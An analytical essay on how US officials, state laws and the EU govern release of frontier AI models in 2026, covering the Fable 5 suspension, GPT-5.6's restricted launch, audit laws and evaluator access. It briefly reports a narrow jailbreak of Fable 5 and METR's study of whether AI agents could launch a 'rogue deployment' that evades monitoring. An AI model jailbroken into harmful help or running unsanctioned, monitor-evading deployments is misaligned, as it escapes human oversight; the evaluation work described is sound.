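Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cybersecurity and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

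The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), finds it notable that an intelligence agency has the final say rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. The designation depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make biological weapons would not be covered.

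The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The order has no pass mark for release and no procedure for a model that the testers consider dangerous.

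The 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though many accounts describe it as a wait before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 September and the government uses the whole period, the partners get the model on 1 October and the public gets it at some later date. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the 30-day limit does not cap the total delay before public release.

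The clause on licensing is also narrow. Nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this restricts only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and under it the order creates no right that a court could enforce. An official could still look for another law to stop a release, and ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used one.

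The agencies finished the framework around its 1 August deadline, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers mostly had no preview.

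It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, discussed it in Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose its early access to American models.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June Anthropic released two models: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, a more capable version with restricted access. A few days later, on 12 June, the company received a letter from Lutnick prohibiting it from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy Bloomberg described in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

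Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, so the export rule also cut off American customers' access to Fable 5.

Accounts differ on how long this lasted because they count to different events. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Headline writers have rounded the episode to either two weeks or three.

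Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to an analysis in Just Security. He cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

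- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground requires the department to test the product, and it has published no test that justified the letter. The best account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the evidence look weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable 5 that essentially consisted of asking the model to read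 some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a report that it thought was the basis for the letter, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

The official testers had apparently found the safeguards strong. In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break them. By Anthropic's account, nobody found a universal jailbreak. That result does not rule out a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards would not stop every attack. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much failure to tolerate. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

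The jailbreak alone also doesn't support the reason Lutnick gave. He told Anthropic that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He would have needed to show that these users could use the jailbreak and that Fable 5 would then give them something they couldn't get from GPT-5.5. He may have had secret evidence. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for its factual basis and technical evaluation in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published.

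Anthropic could have applied for a licence, customer by customer if necessary, but it negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models.

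Testing played a clearer part in Fable 5's return than in its suspension. Anthropic added a new classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests, and admitted that it would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In *Redeploying Claude Fable 5*, the company says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, its findings can't easily explain why the model had to go offline. The findings may have helped Lutnick justify bringing it back, though he hasn't said so.

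### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 rather than ordering it to. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. A source told Axios that these talks began before Anthropic's models went offline (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners.

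Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group had about 20 members and that the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI hadn't expected. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, which is much less restrictive than needing the government's consent. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published anything that settles whether approval was required.

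OpenAI's own test results did not require such a narrow launch. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI did say it wanted a phased release because benchmarks can't capture every way to misuse a model. But Altman wrote that the company was launching a limited preview at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

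No government evaluation behind the request is public. The request also can't have followed a finished version of the process in the executive order, because OpenAI said it was still helping the administration develop that framework. Officials had seen the model's abilities and may have tested it, but outsiders don't know what they found or which result would have satisfied them.

Government testing did matter during the preview. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch soon, provided that no concerns arose in the additional testing period, so OpenAI could have lost that support if the results had been bad. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

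OpenAI had no formal way to appeal. It could refuse the request, argue with Lutnick, or complain in public. It accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a wider release, but said publicly that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders.

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the Center for American Progress in August, Conner argues that government testing did become a licence in practice. He admits that no single step created a licence, but says that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Congress never explicitly granted that power. He thinks the suspension of Fable 5 threatened every other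 developer, and that no government request after it could really be voluntary.

People on the other side of politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June considered the prediction confirmed.

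Conner's argument is more convincing about what developers would now expect than about what OpenAI did. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best model in 90 minutes would fear the same treatment even without a written threat. But OpenAI was already showing its plans to the government before the suspension, so that fear can't explain why it started. It may explain why OpenAI accepted a much narrower launch than it wanted, but nobody has shown this.

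Conner also worries that the administration could use the power politically, as does the libertarian Cato Institute. He imagines it secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats, or holding back a model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested sells its own. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and in the spring CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job after four days.

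That history is a good reason to distrust a secret decision about Anthropic, although it doesn't show that Lutnick's concern was false. The administration also restricted OpenAI, which had contracted to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and it restored Anthropic's models within three weeks. Conner himself accepts that the suspension may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

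A White House official told CNBC in July that the administration doesn't approve releases, but two other people told the broadcaster that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. The order supports the official's account, since it doesn't require developers to submit anything. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, treats the lack of a requirement as a possible weakness because major developers might decline to take part.

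Defenders can add that a month is short for a product that may help people break into power stations, and that governments have long reviewed technology with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. A company may also volunteer to gain early contact with the agencies that buy its products or a say in rules that its smaller competitors haven't seen.

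These replies work reasonably well for the order but not for the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick's restriction was compulsory and had no time limit. It was ordinary in form, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* as the first known use of export controls of its kind. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Normal export control also relies on limits a seller can look up.

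This last point is central to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and somebody accountable, from reserved discretion, in which officials decide case by case and companies depend on their relationships with those officials. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

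| De Mooy's question | What the order provides | What remained secret or undefined |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using a classified cyber benchmark | The threshold and the abilities that count |
| How long can review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | When the clock starts, and what happens if the government isn't satisfied |
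| Who decides who gets access? | The developer and the government choose partners together | The criteria, although about 100 organisations had access by August |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No appeal, and no right enforceable in court | Whether the unpublished framework adds an appeal |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish anything | Whether the government will ever report outcomes |

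By this standard, the order mostly leaves decisions to the government's discretion. The framework may settle some of the questions, but only the government and a few large companies have read it, so it can't help anyone else predict or challenge a decision.

De Mooy draws a comparison with older export rules, under which the government published the length of encryption key that required a licence but kept its code-breaking methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because a company knows its key length from the design, but learns how well a model can hack only by testing it. A published description of dangerous abilities therefore wouldn't let a developer predict, before training ends, whether its model will be covered. A published limit on computing power would make this predictable, but De Mooy concedes that developers can stay under such a limit and still make a model more dangerous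 with cheap extra training. She therefore wants to use a published threshold only to select models for closer testing.

She also proposes letting a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific law and gives its reasons. This would have required officials to explain their actions on GPT-5.6. It would also give developers a reason to provide testers with poor access and wait for the period to end. The government could prevent that by starting the review period only once the testers have everything they need, though it would then need a rule for deciding when they do.

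### Who held the gate?

The government's decisions clearly changed both releases. Fable 5 was already on sale when Lutnick's letter arrived, and Altman said what OpenAI would have done without the request.

It is much harder to connect those decisions to an evaluator's finding. Lutnick suspended Fable 5 even though the US government's own testers, AISI and private organisations had failed to find a universal jailbreak. Whoever reported the narrow jailbreak may have influenced him, but he could have disregarded that report too, since it revealed only minor flaws if Anthropic described it accurately. No evaluator's finding about GPT-5.6 is known.

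The companies had much less freedom to ignore the officials. Anthropic faced criminal penalties. OpenAI could legally have launched as planned, but the launch would have come two weeks after the government showed how quickly it could take a model off the market.

Neither company could contest the evidence properly. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had caused the letter, and it got its models back by negotiating and making promises. OpenAI had weeks of access to senior officials, which a smaller developer probably wouldn't have had, but there was no published standard it could claim to have met.

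In both cases, officials rather than evaluators controlled access to the models. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to give Fable 5 to foreigners. For 12 days, OpenAI needed something close to a licence, although no law required it. Testing gave officials information and perhaps a justification, but they never committed to basing their decisions on the results.

The executive order could change this. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out a mandatory regime but builds the government benchmark that such a regime would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The NSA helps develop that benchmark, and the agency's director decides which models are covered. For now, the designation only opens a voluntary process. If officials insist that every covered model go through review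 before release, the people who write and score the NSA's tests will become gatekeepers, and developers may not be allowed to see the criteria their models must meet.

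## What consequences do laws attach to an outside evaluator's finding?

American officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without any published rule linking their decisions to a test result. Illinois, California and the European Union have since written or begun to enforce rules on outside assessment of AI. None of these rules lets a private evaluator block the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. They mostly leave others to act on the evaluator's finding, and they differ in who can act and how much they can do.

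### Four kinds of legal consequence

Suppose a developer's safety policy promises not to release any model if a simple attack can defeat the model's safeguards against biological misuse. An outside team then finds that such an attack defeats a new model's safeguards. The legal consequences depend on which kind of rule applies.

Under an audit duty, the developer has to let an outsider check its work and usually has to publish something about the outcome. Refusing the audit breaks the law, but a bad result doesn't by itself, so the developer can keep selling the model unless another rule forbids what the auditor found.

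A law has a much stronger effect when it makes the assessor's approval a condition of release, because the developer can't lawfully sell the product without that approval. This is formal gatekeeping, as in German car inspection.

A legal presumption matters in court, usually after somebody has been harmed. A claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove that the company was careless. If the law presumes that a certified company took due care, the court treats the certificate as proof of care until the claimant produces strong enough evidence against it. The company may still sell an uncertified model, but without that protection, and its insurer might then refuse to cover it. A certifier could therefore become a gatekeeper without any formal say over release.

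Finally, a regulator may use the finding as evidence. The regulator decides whether to believe it, whether it shows a breach, and how to respond. The evaluator's influence then depends largely on whether the regulator has other evidence and the staff to check the finding.

The table asks the same five questions about each set of rules. The last row describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rules | What is assessed? | Who chooses and pays? | Who sees the report? | What follows from a bad one? | How can it be contested? |
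|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company's compliance with the Act and its own safety framework | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | No automatic penalty, but the Attorney General can sue over the breach | No appeal against the audit; the developer can defend itself in court |
| California SB 813 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Whoever wants an audit | No duty to publish it | No penalty; a lawsuit may take the audit into account | The other side can dispute it in the lawsuit |
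| California AB 1405 | The auditor's own conduct | The auditor registers and pays a fee | The audited company | Removal of an auditor who breaks the rules | Individuals can report an auditor's misconduct |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's systemic risks | The developer | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The developer reconsiders whether the risk is acceptable | The developer can answer it in its own report |
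| EU AI Act | The model or the company's compliance | The Commission | The Commission | Orders to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and fines for disobeying | A hearing, then the EU courts |
| White House Accord | The company's internal controls | The company, which engages an outside auditor | Nobody has a legal right to it | No legal penalty | No legal procedure |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance and, at the largest developers, whether protection is adequate | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department and the developer | Recommended corrections; fines for breaking audit and reporting rules | In court, if the government seeks a fine |

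### Illinois audits the company's policy

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Otherwise it closely resembles the transparency laws of California and New York. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

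From 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks the company and need not test a model. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but the developer sets the thresholds and chooses which safeguards to promise. An auditor could therefore report full compliance with a weak framework. The developer can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

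Testers such as METR have only an indirect role. When a large developer launches a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were, but it could comply by reporting that none were involved.

The Act partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can make it read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

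State officials have less access than the auditor. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and sends the state the redacted version. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the original. A clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps during a lawsuit.

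### What survived in California

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill provides for a list of organisations qualified to do independent evaluations, though the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, says that it establishes the evaluations themselves under a voluntary framework. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier before developing or deploying AI. The verifiers must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but don't have to report what they found at any company.

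Earlier drafts would have given private evaluators far more power. In the 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three-year terms to certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. Certification would have given the developer a legal presumption in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Software seems to have written both summaries, so the details may be unreliable.

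As it stood in January 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. A later draft, which an Assembly committee analysed, kept the commission and counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The signed law does not create a commission and defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

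The signed law replaces the presumption with a single sentence. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a hospital sued a developer over a faulty model, a presumption of due care would have let the developer produce its certificate and left the hospital to overcome the presumption. Under the signed law, the developer can point to its audit, the hospital can reply that the auditor looked only at paperwork, and the court can decide how much weight to give the audit. The sentence doesn't cover audits with unfavourable findings, so ordinary rules of evidence would determine whether the hospital could use one.

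The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit, or accept work if a financial or other interest would impair their independence. The final version is again milder than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

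California can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. It therefore restricts who can carry out audits rather than which models can be released. Whether an organisation like METR has to register depends on what counts as a covered audit. Under the definition in SB 813, a test of what a model can do would count only if it also checked how a company complies with state law.

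### The EU separates outside testing from enforcement

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do this evaluation.

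The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. They can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one they have already assessed. They can also skip it if they searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable.

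The second exception prevents an evaluator from vetoing a model by refusing to test it when few other evaluators are available. It also gives the developer a reason to search half-heartedly for an evaluator, though the developer has to explain the lack of outside testing to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Act presumes conformity only for companies that follow official European standards. That presumption covers compliance with the Act, not whether a company took due care towards someone it injured. Until those standards exist, the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't create a legal presumption. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other means.

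The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access that may include the source code. Unlike the evaluators that companies hire under the code of practice, these experts would work for an authority that can order a model off the market.

### One failed safeguard in Illinois and the EU

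In the earlier example, an outside team the developer hired before launch shows that a simple jailbreak gets past the new model's safeguards and makes it give useful help with a biological weapon. The developer considers the attack impractical and launches the model anyway in February 2028.

In Illinois the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by launch day. It can redact sensitive parts, but it breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about the risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

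The next step may take months. Suppose the annual auditor starts work in the autumn, compares the launch with the company's framework and reports in November that the company broke its promise. The report must describe the deviation and the company's reasons for it, along with any recommendations for better compliance. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and to send the redacted version to the state. By then the model has been on sale for about ten months.

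The Attorney General decides whether to sue, and if he does, he has to prove in court that the company broke its own framework. The audit may help him know what to look for, although the company may have redacted the page he needs. The company can argue that its framework allowed the launch. If it loses, it pays at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but the Act doesn't provide for an order to withdraw the model.

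In the EU, a developer that has signed the code has promised to release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, so it must justify to itself any launch that goes ahead despite the outside result. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of launch, and include any available reports from its outside evaluators. Officials can therefore read the evaluators' own account within days, whereas in Illinois they would get the developer's summary.

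The AI Office can ask for more information or begin its own evaluation. A panel of independent scientists set up under the Act can also prompt it to act by issuing a formal alert. Under Article 93, if the Commission's evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards or, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

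The developer can contest all this more easily than Anthropic could contest the suspension of Fable 5. The Commission must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, hear the developer first. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may accept and make binding, or go to the EU's courts.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million in Illinois, or 0.005% of that revenue, and $600 million in the EU. A large company could treat the Illinois fine as a minor cost of launching on time. But the EU figure is only a maximum, and the European Commission may decide not to act at all.

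The original outside team has limited power in both systems, and its finding can start an inquiry but can't compel one. The experts the Commission appoints have more legal weight, because the Commission can demand safeguards over a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises serious concern. Even then, the Commission decides whether to demand them.

### Who can stop a release?

The EU makes some outside evaluators formal gatekeepers, but not for general-purpose models. The AI Act's rules on high-risk AI had not yet taken effect in late 2026. Under those rules, makers of certain biometric systems who have not fully followed official European standards will need a certificate from an accredited private body before they can sell the systems. For general-purpose models, the developer decides on release and the European Commission can overrule it.

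Illinois lets a developer that fails its safety audit decide whether to keep operating in the state. The only document a large developer must file before operating a frontier model there is a disclosure statement, required from 2027, which lists its names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

An Illinois audit could still affect access through customers. DLA Piper thinks it is unclear whether the public reports will affect companies that build products on the audited models. If large buyers refused to deal with any developer whose auditor found a material deviation, the auditor would in effect become a gatekeeper. In California, an insurer might insist on an audit because a court can consider it, but that pressure is weaker than it would have been with a presumption.

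The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside auditors even less legal force. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that advertised its compliance while secretly ignoring the auditor might still face a claim under older laws that it had misled customers or investors.

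### The federal proposal

The Great American AI Act, the federal draft from June 2026, would have gone furthest in giving outside assessors power. Its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, later split it up, and its frontier safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under that bill, large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

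Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would have to judge whether the company's protection is good enough. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is the judgement that an evaluator could leave to the two officials in the earlier example.

The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months and recommend corrections. Both would receive the report at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason not to miss problems, but it may also encourage them to recommend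 safeguards they don't think necessary. A developer that refused to adopt those safeguards would have a licensed expert's objection on file with the government.

The government may have limited power to act on such an objection. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill does allow fines of up to $1 million a day, and court orders, against developers that break its audit and reporting rules.

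The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, but the new text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

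If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Representative Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Lieu's bill would also let states keep stricter rules.

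## Who controls what evaluators may see and publish?

From 2028 an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to see the documents it reasonably needs. The private evaluators who worked inside American developers in 2026 had no such right. The developers chose them, decided what they could look at and often had a say in what they could publish. Developers are therefore gatekeepers too, because they control what outsiders can learn about an unreleased model.

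### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February. METR assessed companies rather than single models, so it can repeat the exercise at intervals without waiting for a model launch.

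Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also drew on system cards, its own tests and the results of an exercise in which it attacked Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

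METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

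METR explained why the pilot couldn't hold the companies firmly to account. A company could leave the study without METR revealing that it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved the disclosure of any of its information. Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

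METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it acknowledged that this had affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It generally accepted redactions unless it had a strong reason to object, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that wanted to mislead its readers would be very unlikely to publish this list, but readers still can't tell how much difference these choices made.

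### How accurate findings can give a biased picture

Dependence on access can bias a report even if every measurement in it is correct. Suppose an evaluator invites ten developers to join a study, and three of them have monitoring systems that their agents can evade. Each developer learns its own result in private and may then leave without readers being told. If two of those three leave, the evaluator accurately reports that one developer in eight has the problem, although the true figure is three in ten. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that ten developers started. If the evaluator could disclose that two unnamed developers had left, readers would at least know that the true figure was between one and three in ten.

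There is no sign that anyone left METR's pilot, but if someone had left quietly, there would be no sign of it. METR's general confidentiality rules make an exit even harder to detect. METR says that at the strictest level, even the name of the developer it is working with stays within the project team.

Redactions have a similar effect if companies mostly remove what embarrasses them. METR assured readers that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That helps readers who trust METR's judgement of what is important, but those who might have weighed the evidence differently can't assess what was removed.

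An evaluator may also demand better evidence for claims that would annoy its host. Suppose it publishes a reassuring claim when it is 70% sure but an unflattering one only when it is 90% sure. If it is 80% sure of one claim of each kind, readers will see only the reassuring one. METR described a milder practice, in which it dropped claims that were both marginal and hard to defend, but it didn't say whether it had held flattering claims to the same standard.

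Heather Douglas would let a scientist ask for more evidence where a mistake would harm the public, but here much of the harm falls on the evaluator, which might lose its access. METR could answer that its access also serves the public, because if a developer shuts it out after one harsh report, it can't write the next. This argument has some merit, but it would also justify softening almost any report, and evaluators would be most tempted to use it when their findings are worst.

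The same worry influenced METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research in the summer of 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and its feedback led the investigators to edit the structure, emphasis and tone. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that they had not wanted to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

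Despite this dependence, METR published a critical review in May 2026, and Anthropic continued to work with it. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. METR had spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

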